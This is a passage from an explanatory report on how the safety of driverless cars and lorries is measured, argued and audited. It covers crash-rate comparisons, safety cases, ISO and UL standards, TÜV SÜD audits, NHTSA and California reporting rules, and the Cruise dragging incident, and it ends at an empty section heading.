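Jang avoided the need for mileage data by comparing the types of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have. Turns across oncoming traffic accounted for less than half as large a share of crashes for automated cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. Both results fit Waymo's figures. Jang used a language model to classify the crash descriptions, and it agreed with the federal data on crash type only 74% of the time, although the findings held up in most of the checks for classification errors. This kind of comparison can't show how often a company's cars crash, so a fleet with an unusually harmless mix of crashes could still have far too many.

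Federal rules require companies to report their crashes but not how far they drove, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless miles. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles and 50 involving Cruise vehicles, but crash rates can't be calculated without mileage. Ten crashes could be an excellent or a terrible record, depending on whether the vehicles drove 50 million miles or 500,000.

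Figures from Tesla, Aurora or Baidu would each need a different comparison. When a customer supervises a Tesla, its crash rate reflects both the car and the person, so only miles with nobody responsible for driving would be comparable with Waymo's. Aurora's automated lorries need to be compared with human-driven lorries on the same motorways, and Baidu's robotaxis with human drivers in the Chinese cities where they operate. Nobody can make these comparisons if a company publishes only its total miles, or its miles per crash using its own definition of a crash.

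### The cost of waiting

Collecting more evidence takes time, and people keep dying in ordinary crashes in the meantime. Kalra made this argument too, in a 2017 RAND study with David Groves. According to Waymo's summary, the study compared introducing cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that the earlier start could prevent more harm.

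About 36,600 people died on US roads in 2018. Suppose automated cars take over a tenth of all driving, which accounts for a tenth of the deaths. If they are 10% safer than people, they save about 370 lives a year, so waiting ten years for a better car would mean about 3,700 more deaths. Starting early would instead add about 3,700 deaths over those ten years if the cars turned out to be 10% more dangerous. Proving from deaths alone that a car is 10% safer would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. The argument for starting early is therefore weakest for a car that is only slightly safer, because nobody could know that it was safer.

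It is much stronger for a fleet with Waymo's injury record, since a large advantage leaves more room for error. Responding to the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), said that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. In the same statement, GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, he complained that the public expects automated cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths human drivers cause.

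The number of crashes a fleet prevents also depends on what its passengers would have done otherwise. Waymo's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes holds only if each robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. If only half do, because some passengers would have taken a train and the cars drive some miles empty, the reduction falls to about 330. If fewer than 18% do, the service adds injury crashes overall, even though each mile is far safer than one driven by a person. The true share is probably well above 18%, but it affects how many lives are lost to a delay.

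Even a large average benefit doesn't settle how a company should run its cars, because some people may still be at greater risk. A fleet could halve injuries overall but triple them among wheelchair users if its software often failed to recognise wheelchairs. Waymo's figures show no such increase for pedestrians or cyclists as a whole, but they don't separate out groups of pedestrians, such as wheelchair users.

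Other harms are avoidable. If a fleet saves fifty lives a year but kills one person through a known bug that engineers could fix in a week, the lives saved don't excuse leaving the bug in place, because the company can fix it and still save them. The case against delay compares robotaxis with human drivers, while this objection compares them with the same robotaxis run more carefully. Both can be right, and a regulator can often act on both by restricting the faulty part of the service while the rest continues.

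Philip Koopman's criticism of Waymo after the San Francisco blackout was about avoidable harm. A low crash rate on ordinary days doesn't show that a company will suspend service promptly in an emergency, or that its cars can handle an earthquake. Koopman and the law professor William Widen have argued more generally that a lower average risk isn't enough if a vehicle drives negligently or shifts risk onto vulnerable people.

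Waymo uses the RAND study to explain why it doesn't wait for perfection, but it also says that a statistically significant reduction in crashes doesn't establish that a car is "safe enough". It decides that before each release, through its internal safety process and safety case, and later uses crash statistics to check whether the process worked. This division is sensible, but it means the decision to release rests largely on evidence outsiders can't see.

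### Breaking rules without crashing

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it. Potter reports that the California DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. In June, the company had told federal regulators that its cars had entered freeway work zones more than a dozen times.

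Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. Even if that and its reported 95% reduction in serious crashes are both true, the DMV's order can still be reasonable. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets, so it provides no evidence that the cars are safe on freeways.

Even a freeway crash rate might not reveal the problem. Suppose a car meets a closed work zone every 50,000 miles, drives into one in 20 of them, and injures someone in one of every 200 incursions. That would be one injury crash of this kind in 200 million miles, too few to notice in Waymo's overall rate of about 134 injury crashes over that distance. Yet one in every 20 cars reaching a closure would drive into the area where the road crew is working.

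Other people also prevent some crashes. The officer on Interstate 280 prevented one by forcing the car to slow down, just as a safety driver hides a test car's mistakes by taking over. Some harm doesn't involve a collision at all. Stalled robotaxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes during the blackout, but that delay wouldn't count in any of Waymo's crash rates.

To find faults like these, a company has to count how often its cars meet a work zone, a police stop or an emergency vehicle, and how often the cars respond correctly.

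## Safety cases and the people who check them

Suppose a company reports that its cars responded correctly to 990 of 1,000 work zones. Whether that is good enough depends on what the company claims about its cars and what happened in the other ten. In a safety case, the company sets out this reasoning by dividing a broad safety claim into narrower ones, giving evidence for each, and explaining why the evidence is sufficient. A reviewer can then challenge one step without having to accept or reject the whole case.

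### An argument about school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus while it flashes its red lights and children get on or off. On an undivided road, drivers in both directions usually have to stop. The following example, with illustrative numbers, shows how a company might argue that its robotaxis obey this rule.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With this software release, a car in the approved area illegally passes a stopped school bus in fewer than one of every 10,000 encounters |
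| Argument | The car obeys the rule if it detects the bus and its lights in time, works out that the law requires a stop, stays stopped until the lights go off, and gets no mistaken instruction from a remote assistant |
| Evidence | Detection tests on recorded buses; simulated and track approaches from each direction; supervised trips on school routes; drills for remote assistants |
| Assumptions | Local buses look like those in the tests; the map shows which roads have a central barrier |
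| Defeaters | Low sun washes out the lights; a parked lorry hides half the bus; the car stops, then follows another driver who moves off early |
| Indicator | Illegal passes per 10,000 encounters, counted with cameras on the buses |

All four conditions in the argument have to hold. If each fails once in 10,000 encounters, the car will pass illegally about four times in 10,000, and the claim is false. For the claim to be true, each condition can fail, on average, only once in 40,000 encounters.

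Road driving alone could hardly supply enough evidence. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass. If the fifteen-car fleet from the earlier examples meets a total of ten stopped buses each school day, reaching 30,000 will take more than 16 school years. The company therefore needs simulation and track tests, and it must add a claim to its safety case that the simulator reproduces flashing lights as a real camera would record them.

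A defeater is a fact that would make the claim false or the evidence irrelevant. Video of an illegal pass counts directly against the claim. Other defeaters leave the test results accurate but much less useful. For example, if every test bus was in full view, the results are a poor guide to how the car responds to a bus half hidden behind a lorry. A good case lists such possibilities and records how engineers ruled each one out.

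The company uses the indicator to check whether the claim still holds in service. The count of illegal passes shouldn't come from the car's own log. Many US school districts already mount cameras on their buses to catch drivers who pass illegally, and those recordings don't depend on what the car detected. If a large fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a week and the claim is true, three illegal passes should occur in only about one week in 870, so three in a week would be strong evidence that the claim is false.

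*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company should maintain a safety argument. Engineers start from a general template, adapt it to a particular vehicle and its roads, and keep revising it after the vehicle enters service. When an indicator crosses its threshold, they look for the root cause. They may then correct an assumption or the threshold, change the structure of the argument, or repair the template so that the next project doesn't have the same flaw.

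Adjusting a threshold can be legitimate, since the first one may have been a guess, but it's also an easy way to turn a failing result into a passing one. A company that raised its limit from three illegal passes to six could keep its safety case intact without changing the car. Someone outside the team that runs the service should therefore approve any such change.

Loba and colleagues illustrate their method with automated lorries that must not drive in heavy snow. Their template includes claims that the lorry measures its conditions correctly and recognises when it has left its operational design domain, but no claim that it then responds. Engineers could therefore support every claim in the template for a lorry that detects heavy snow and keeps driving. In their example, Loba and colleagues add the claim that the lorry begins a manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition when it recognises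 that it has left the domain. They also suggest two indicators, the share of heavy snowfalls the lorry misses and the share of manoeuvres that end in a safe stop.

### Four standards and a neural network

Companies can base part of this reasoning on ISO 26262 (2018), which covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Under the standard, engineers identify what could fail, rate how dangerous each failure would be, and trace each safety requirement through the design to a test. In the school-bus case, they would use it to argue that if a camera breaks, the car cannot keep driving as if the road were clear.

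ISO 21448 (2022) covers safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. It sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. The *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) from Aurora, a US developer of automated lorries, gives examples. Icy roads are a known danger, so Aurora keeps its lorries off them. A lorry carrying wind-turbine blades would have been an unknown danger if nobody had thought of it. Engineers try to find the unknown dangers and then fix or avoid them.

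ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to artificial intelligence, including the choice of training data and how an error in a learned component leads to dangerous driving. UL 4600 is organised around the safety case. It sets out the topics a safety case for an autonomous product should address and uses performance indicators to check the case's claims once the product is in service, but the company sets most of the pass/fail thresholds.

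Machine learning makes all four standards harder to apply. ISO 26262 works best when an engineer can point to the part of the design that meets a requirement, but a neural network has no separate part for recognising school buses. Retraining it to recognise cyclists could change how it responds to a bus. ISO 21448 depends on finding the conditions that trigger mistakes, but a network can fail because of a small change in brightness that no engineer would think to list. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a company to show that its training data are complete enough, but nobody can say in general how many pictures of buses in low sun that takes. UL 4600 is flexible enough to accommodate a learned system, but it therefore relies heavily on the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case.

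According to Loba and colleagues, companies often leave writing the safety case until the end, and some engineers read ISO 26262 that way, although it allows them to revisit earlier steps. UL 4600 lends itself to using the case to guide development from the start. A team that drafts the school-bus argument early might find that it has no recordings made at dusk, while there is still time to collect them.

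### When an explanation counts as evidence

When a car that uses a neural network passes a stopped bus, engineers need to know why, and they often use software that tries to explain the network's output. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) examined whether such explanations are the kind of evidence a safety case needs. They derived 19 criteria from the two full ISO standards, ISO/PAS 8800, and AMLAS, a University of York guide to assuring machine learning. They scored six kinds of explanation method on whether their output could meet each criterion at all, however well engineers applied them.

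The most common method in a survey of 84 papers on explaining automated driving is SHAP, which ranks inputs by how much each contributed to the result. For the bus, it might rank speed first, then distance, then brightness. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain of causes. For example, low sun might wash out the lights, causing a missed detection and then an illegal pass. A ranked list doesn't show which factor caused which, so better engineering cannot turn it into a causal chain.

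A structural causal model is a diagram with arrows showing which variables affect which others, along with an estimate of each effect. The researchers gave it 8 points out of 8 for identifying hazards and gave the best non-causal method 3. Causal methods also scored clearly higher for choosing training data and investigating incidents. In the other four stages of development and operation, at least one non-causal method scored as well or better.

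These scores depend on how the researchers read the standards. They took "cause" to mean what would happen if someone changed one variable and left the rest alone, and they acknowledge that a looser reading would favour causal methods less. They also did the scoring themselves, and all four work for NVIDIA, which supplied the driving model and data for their experiment. They plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring.

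The experiment gives a good reason to check a causal diagram before accepting it. The researchers took 1,996 clips of real driving and added seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog, rain and extra brightness. At their main statistical setting, the causal model found that only three of the seven affected the planned path. Comparing the disturbed clips directly with the originals showed an effect for all seven. A program that diagnosed the cause from its downstream effects was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the most common cause.

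The driving model also wrote a short reason for each choice. In the quarter of disturbed cases where the planned path moved furthest, by more than about 15 metres, the written reason changed only 48% of the time. An explanation such as "stopping for the school bus" is therefore weak evidence that the bus caused the stop. A more convincing test would be to remove only the bus from the simulation and check whether the car still stops.

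### How Waymo decides a release is ready

Waymo uses the term "safety case" somewhat differently from the school-bus example. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company's safety framework contains the methods and committees it uses to approve a release, while its safety case documents that framework and tests whether it is credible. The case is therefore largely an argument that the approval process works. This approach suits software that changes often, because engineers don't need a new argument for every release, but it relies heavily on the process to catch a fault in any particular release.

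*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo applies before it approves major software, a new area or a new vehicle. For one criterion, reviewers compare the car with a model of an alert, sober driver in conflicts that another road user starts. For another, they compare the predicted crash rate at each level of severity with a human benchmark. Other criteria cover cybersecurity, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop improperly or need retrieval.

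The school-bus rule would come under compliance with traffic law. Engineers turn each law into requirements they can test and set minimum scores for groups of scenarios. For the most important behaviours, they also compare the car's success rate per encounter against a target.

No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues at Waymo say that nobody can yet express so many different risks as a single number, so committees have to weigh them together. A steering committee and a Safety Board, both made up of Waymo's own people, take part in the decision. If a requirement hasn't passed its tests, Waymo assesses the risk and tracks it if it rates above "Very Low".

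Waymo published its criteria and decision-making structure but not its targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. They have a point, because a published number means little if each company counts "improper stops" in its own way. But without the targets, outsiders can't tell a strict test from an easy one. The paper appeared seven months before the San Francisco power cut, and its criterion for stranded cars already accounted for fleet size. Because Waymo didn't publish the target for that criterion, outsiders can't tell whether it failed to consider a citywide blackout, underestimated one, or judged the risk acceptable.

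### What Aurora meant by "closed"

Aurora promised not to run lorries without drivers between Dallas and Houston until it had closed its safety case for that route. Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* explains how the company closes each claim in a safety case. A team decides early what would satisfy the claim. Other teams assemble the evidence. Employees called Safety Case Leads assess it and can demand more, and the claim closes when they're satisfied. The five groups of claims cover whether the lorry drives well, fails safely, keeps improving and withstands attacks or accidents, and whether the company is trustworthy.

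Aurora said its safety case was 97% closed at the end of October 2024. By the end of January 2025 it was 99% complete, according to Axios' *How safe is safe enough?*. These figures measure progress rather than safety, because they don't show which claims remain open. In a case with 1,000 equally weighted claims, the last 30 could all be about training records or all about emergency braking. Aurora's rule that every claim must close before launch was therefore much more informative than the percentage.

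A "closed" safety case could still contain known risks. When a requirement fails its tests, Aurora's Safety Review Board can accept the risk or have it reduced or removed. The board consists of senior managers, and the release process also covers business and legal questions. Any employee can report a problem that might ground the fleet, which gives some protection against a rushed decision. An outside advisory board, which includes a former head of NHTSA, also meets with the company monthly. Aurora describes this board as advisory, not as able to stop a launch.

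FleetOwner reported that the lorries had covered just over 1,200 miles without a driver by their launch in spring 2025. California now requires 500,000 driverless miles before commercial service, so the Texas launch relied far more on the safety case than a launch under California's rule would.

As part of its evidence, Aurora simulated fatal crashes involving human-driven lorries on the route between 2018 and 2022. It reported that its system would have prevented all 29 crashes started by a vehicle it could have been driving. Even if the simulation were perfect and the crashes representative, 29 successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 10%. As with Waymo's Chandler simulation, the results also provide little evidence about new kinds of crash.

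Aurora published its framework of claims, the conditions its lorries could drive in and an outline of its decision process, but not the completed case, including the standard of proof for each claim and the risks its board accepted. Many companies disclose less. Axios notes that the voluntary safety reports companies send to NHTSA vary in depth, and that some read like marketing brochures.

### Audits that companies commission

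Outside auditors can see some information that the public cannot. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has carried out at least four reviews for Aurora and Waymo. Aurora described the first in its safety report, and Waymo announced the second (Waymo, 2024) and then the other two together (Waymo, 2025).

| Subject | What TÜV SÜD did | Result, as the company reported it |
|---|---|---|
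| Aurora's safety management, 2024 | Two months of document review and interviews, including with the chief executive and randomly chosen staff | Effective, and beyond what industry guidance asks |
| Waymo's first-responder programme, 2024 | Review against industry best practice; tests on a closed course | Programme validated; car could recognise officers' instructions |
| Waymo's safety-case programme, 2025 | Review of policies; interviews and checks that staff follow them | Follows industry guidance and ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases |
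| Waymo's remote-assistance programme, 2025 | Review of training and practice; site visit of several days | Follows industry guidance on remote assistance |

Gatik, which runs automated lorries between warehouses and similar sites, also hired an outside auditor to validate parts of its safety case, Axios reports.

Three of the four reviews mainly concerned documents, training and management. Such reviews are useful because a company with a poor process will eventually release something dangerous, and an audit of the process has some bearing on every later release. But an auditor could confirm that each claim about school buses had an owner, a deadline and a test report on file without noticing that all the tests took place at noon.

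In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer told a US Senate committee in written testimony that the company's safety efforts had recently had an independent audit. Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026) reports that federal agencies were then investigating Waymo robotaxis for driving past stopped school buses, a fault over which the company had already recalled its software. These statements can both be true because the audit, as Waymo describes it, checked how the company manages its safety case, not whether its cars stop for school buses.

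The remote-assistance audit has a similar gap. Waymo announced the audit in November 2025, a month before the blackout in which requests for help overwhelmed its staff. The auditor, TÜV SÜD, had visited the operation and examined its training, but the announcement doesn't mention a drill with hundreds of simultaneous requests.

Only the first-responder review included tests of how the car behaves, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). Two years later, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because they could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. TÜV SÜD's earlier result may still have been right, since the software had changed in the meantime and a few staged encounters could easily miss an occasional fault. An audit result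 should therefore state the software version it applies to and an expiry date.

An auditor's access to evidence can matter as much as the audit's scope. Suppose a safety case rests on 1,000 test reports and 10% of them have a serious flaw. An auditor who draws 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one flawed report. If the company selects the 30, the chance could be close to zero. Aurora's auditors interviewed some employees chosen at random, which is a good sign. Neither company states in its account who selected the documents.

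The guidance used in these reviews came largely from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Aurora says it has taken an active role in the group's work, and Waymo says it has spent years informing industry best practices. Companies know a lot about their own technology, so their involvement makes the guidance better informed. But an auditor who follows it will probably miss anything the whole industry has overlooked.

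Aurora commissioned its audit, and Waymo presumably paid for its own, although it doesn't say so in its announcements. Neither company says that TÜV SÜD can delay a release. Both announced the favourable conclusions without a full report of what the auditors sampled, criticised or asked them to correct.

### Reviewers who can say no

A regulator may know less about a system than a hired auditor, but it can refuse permission. California's DMV can consult outside experts on a safety case but doesn't have to, so the quality of the review depends on whether the department recognises when it needs help. A reviewer who doesn't know that retraining can alter unrelated behaviour may not think to ask for someone who does. Any expert the department consults would also need to request the underlying test results.

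In Great Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency, part of the Department for Transport, approves vehicles. Manufacturers pay for its work, but they can't get the same British approval from a more lenient agency. Its assessors can combine document review with physical tests, so they don't have to rely only on the company's account of how a vehicle behaves. They approve only the vehicle, however, and a safe vehicle can still be used in a badly run service. Whoever permits and supervises the operation has to judge, for example, whether enough remote assistants are on duty during a storm.

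Railways offer a middle course. When a European railway makes a significant change, such as installing new signalling, an independent assessor reviews how it identified and controlled the hazards. The railway often appoints and pays the assessor, much as Aurora did, but the assessor needs accreditation or official recognition. The railway still makes the decision, though unlike Aurora it has to justify in writing any decision to reject the assessor's conclusions.

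This model would need some changes for robotaxis, because a driving system can change every few weeks, while a signalling system may run for years with few alterations. Fully assessing every release would be expensive and could delay safety fixes. An assessor could instead review the whole safety case once a year and examine major releases in between, with the right to inspect any other release at short notice.

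### Bias, expertise and independence

The most serious objection to safety cases is that people usually write them to get something approved. Loba and colleagues give a related motive, the wish to avoid legal liability, as a key reason to have a coherent argument. Authors with such motives tend to look for evidence that supports their claim, and a long, well-organised document can make weak evidence look stronger.

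Flawed safety cases have contributed to deaths in aviation. In 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, and that the case had missed serious dangers. An independent adviser had endorsed the work without checking it properly. Loba and colleagues cite the review to warn against engineers gathering evidence first and then building the argument around whatever they have.

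Their remedy is to write the argument first, so that missing evidence shows up as a gap. Aurora decides in advance what would satisfy a claim for the same purpose, and Waymo says it designed its method to minimise confirmation bias. These precautions are sensible, but a team can still set itself an easy test. It helps more to assign someone to find flaws in the case and give them credit for each one. There is little direct evidence on how well any of this works for automated vehicles. Loba and colleagues demonstrate their process on a small example and don't compare it with another method.

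Critics also doubt that auditors know enough. Few people can judge whether 5,000 pictures of school buses are sufficient for a particular network, and many of them work for the companies that need auditing. But an auditor can test the result without understanding every component. The Michigan assessment described earlier treats the driving software as a closed box, and an auditor could likewise choose 50 school-bus scenarios and watch the company run them. Such tests would find common faults but not rare ones, so someone would still have to examine the data and the argument.

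Staying independent is harder for an auditor that hopes for another contract. TÜV SÜD completed its four reviews for the two companies within about a year and a half. Repeat work helps an auditor understand the technology, and TÜV SÜD's mobility director says independent confirmation helps build public trust. A large certification company also has a reputation to protect, but that reputation is at risk only if outsiders can find out what it checked and what it missed. They would need a published report that lists the claims examined, the faults found and the software release reviewed.

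## What incident reports record and miss

Once a fleet is in service, outsiders learn about its failures mainly from incident reports, most of them written by the company that runs the cars. Readers need to know which events the company must report, what it can leave out, and whether anyone would notice a missing report.

In the United States, the main reporting duty comes from the federal Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. It requires the companies it names to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or level 2 driver assistance, where a person is still driving. The current terms, set out in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. AAMVA, which represents state motor vehicle agencies, calls the order the only mechanism of its kind now operating.

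### One collision, from the street to the public file

Suppose one of the fifteen robotaxis from the earlier example, now operating without a safety driver, turns right on 3 March and knocks a cyclist off her bicycle at five miles an hour. She says her wrist hurts a little and rides home. Two days later, a doctor finds that the wrist is broken.

The company first has to find out about the collision. The car's sensors may register the contact, but a light knock can go unnoticed. NHTSA's order defines notice broadly, so a complaint, a news story or a lawsuit starts the reporting period even if the company hasn't verified it. If nobody complains and the car detects nothing, the period never starts. The agency's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than one without it simply because it learns about more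 of them.

The company then has to classify the event. It counts as a reportable crash only if a physical impact causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, and the automated system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. Because the car hit a cyclist, this crash goes in the most urgent category, whether or not she was hurt. If she had swerved and missed the car by a few centimetres, the company would not have had to report anything.

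The company must report a crash in that category within five calendar days of notice, in this case by 8 March. The report might well describe the injury as a sore wrist. If the company hears about the fracture later in March, it has until 15 April to update the report. But NHTSA says companies don't have to seek further details, so if the cyclist never gets in touch, the original description will probably stand.

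An NHTSA analyst reads the report to decide whether to investigate. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which justifies the order's paperwork, estimates that 9,574 reports and updates will arrive each year and that three-quarters of them will take 15 minutes each to review. Those reviews alone would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person, not counting the more difficult quarter. An analyst can spot a serious injury in 15 minutes, but that is hardly enough time to discover that a plausible account has left something out.

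The agency publishes the reports monthly. It removes the day of the crash, the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number and any personal information, and it withholds anything the company has properly claimed as confidential. A reader might learn only that a robotaxi hit a cyclist in March and that she had a minor injury.

### What the 2025 amendment changed

The amendment reduced the reporting burden in several ways:

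| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, update if important facts change |
| Minor crash of an automated car | Every crash, monthly | Monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit something |
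| Month with no crashes | Report saying so | No report |
| Crash involving two reporting companies | Both report | One reports, unless the other has materially different information |

Companies must still report a crash within five days if an airbag deploys or, for automated cars, if a vehicle needs towing. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

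Giving companies five days instead of one to report a crash probably loses little. NHTSA says that its follow-up often didn't begin for several days, and that most companies contact it directly after a notable crash.

The change to the reporting of minor crashes is a bigger problem. If a robotaxi brakes for no good reason and the car behind bumps it, causing $800 of damage and no injuries, the company no longer has to report it. Jang found that automated cars are hit from behind unusually often, and these reports could have helped show whether unpredictable braking was to blame. The new threshold also means that crash counts from before and after the change can't be compared directly. A company that used to report 100 crashes a year, including 30 minor bumps like this one, would now report 70 even if its driving hadn't improved.

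Missing reports are also harder to notice, because an outsider can't tell whether a company that filed nothing for a month had no crashes or failed to report one.

In May 2026, NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) responds to fourteen public comments, most of which supported a three-year extension but also proposed changes. The agency declined to require reports of near misses because reporting them would add to companies' work. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to ask for near-miss reports.

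Other federal plans are less certain. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme on safety and transparency. The federal rulemaking agenda, published through the Office of Management and Budget, includes a possible rule on testing automated driving systems that would also identify metrics for tracking safety outcomes.

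### Why the counts mislead

To estimate paperwork, NHTSA forecasts that companies will report about 5,425 crashes of automated vehicles and 3,704 crashes involving level 2 systems each year. The agency calls the level 2 figure a high-end estimate. The automated-vehicle figure looks high too. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that California's public dashboard listed 572 automated-vehicle crashes in 2026 up to 19 November, and more than half of the driverless miles in Waymo's published comparison were in California. NHTSA may have allowed for rapid growth, or its forecast and California's count may cover different kinds of crash.

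Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572. That sounds damning, but it means little without mileage. Suppose all the companies together drove 100 million automated miles in the state:

| | Waymo | All other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 536 | 36 |
| Crashes per million miles, if Waymo drove 97 million | 5.5 | 12 |
| Crashes per million miles, if Waymo drove 80 million | 6.7 | 1.8 |

The number of crashes is the same in both cases, but Waymo's crash rate is less than half its competitors' in the first and almost four times theirs in the second.

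California's older data on test drives with safety drivers show how accounting for mileage can change a comparison between companies. In 2025, Nuro recorded 244 disengagements, Waymo 174 and Zoox 20, according to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026). Nuro's count was only 40% higher than Waymo's, but Waymo drove 3.3 million miles and Nuro fewer than 160,000, so Nuro's rate per mile was about 30 times as high. This comparison is still rough, given the weaknesses of disengagement counts.

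The same problem affects Tesla's federal numbers. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, written shortly before the change of administration in January 2025, cites a Reuters report that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported under the order. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that Tesla had more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies did, and collected more crash data in real time than they did. Tesla reportedly thought the data could mislead consumers. That concern was reasonable, but the best remedy would be to publish miles driven as well, which the order doesn't require.

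### What California now collects

California does ask for mileage. Its 2026 rules also cover system failures, immobilizations and hard braking, which can occur without a crash. Companies submit the data in standard electronic templates, so analysts can compare fleets without first reconciling different formats.

Each category misses some relevant events. A car that drives into a closed work zone produces no system-failure report if all its parts are working, and immobilization reports may leave out shorter stalls. Hard braking can indicate a near miss, but the total doesn't separate appropriate stops, such as for a child, from unnecessary ones, such as for a shadow. It also omits cases where the car fails to detect the child and never brakes.

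Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to send a company a Notice of AV Noncompliance when one of its cars commits a moving violation. Before that, officers had no equivalent of a ticket for a driverless car. When an officer in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, there was no driver to cite. According to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026), a company that receives a notice must report the details to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours in more serious cases.

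These notices are especially useful because someone outside the company starts the record. Philip Koopman told Speedway Media that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but that a documented record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns. The number of notices will depend heavily on where police patrol, so it can't be used as a violation rate. Garcia (2026), in *Calif. AV Notices Reshape Crash Data Preservation, Discovery*, suggests the process may also affect how companies respond to crashes and handle evidence in lawsuits.

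The crash dashboard gives an early public count, but the new categories have had little time to show a trend. July to September 2026 was the first full quarter after the rules took effect in April.

### The Cruise case

Before these changes, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis across San Francisco. A crash involving one of them showed how badly a reporting system can fail when a company leaves out the most important fact.

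On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing Market Street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her at about 19 miles an hour and stopped. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour, and stopped with her still underneath. Firefighters freed her, and she survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why the car had moved. Exponent concluded that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and had therefore pulled over instead of staying still. The software also failed to recognise that a person was under the car. Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback after a crash, but here it caused further injuries. A human driver who had just seen someone go under the car would probably not have moved.

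On 3 October, Cruise employees met officials from the DMV, NHTSA and the San Francisco mayor's office. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its dealings with regulators. The firm concluded that the employees in the meetings had tried to play the full video, but that poor internet connections had probably stopped some officials from seeing all of it clearly. The employees did not mention the dragging aloud, and Cruise also left it out of an account it gave journalists.

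Cruise's first written report to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and so did the update ten days after the crash. The DMV said it had seen footage only up to the car's first stop, had learned about the dragging from another government agency, and had received the full video on 13 October after asking for it. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video on 3 October.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned.

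Cruise published both outside reviews in January 2024. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. Because Cruise commissioned the investigation, outsiders had reason to be cautious about that conclusion, but they could read the detailed findings.

The penalties came later:

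| Authority | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | 2024 | $1.5 million penalty, a corrective action plan and closer reporting |
| US Department of Justice | 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine; Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation |

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

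### When the operator controls the evidence

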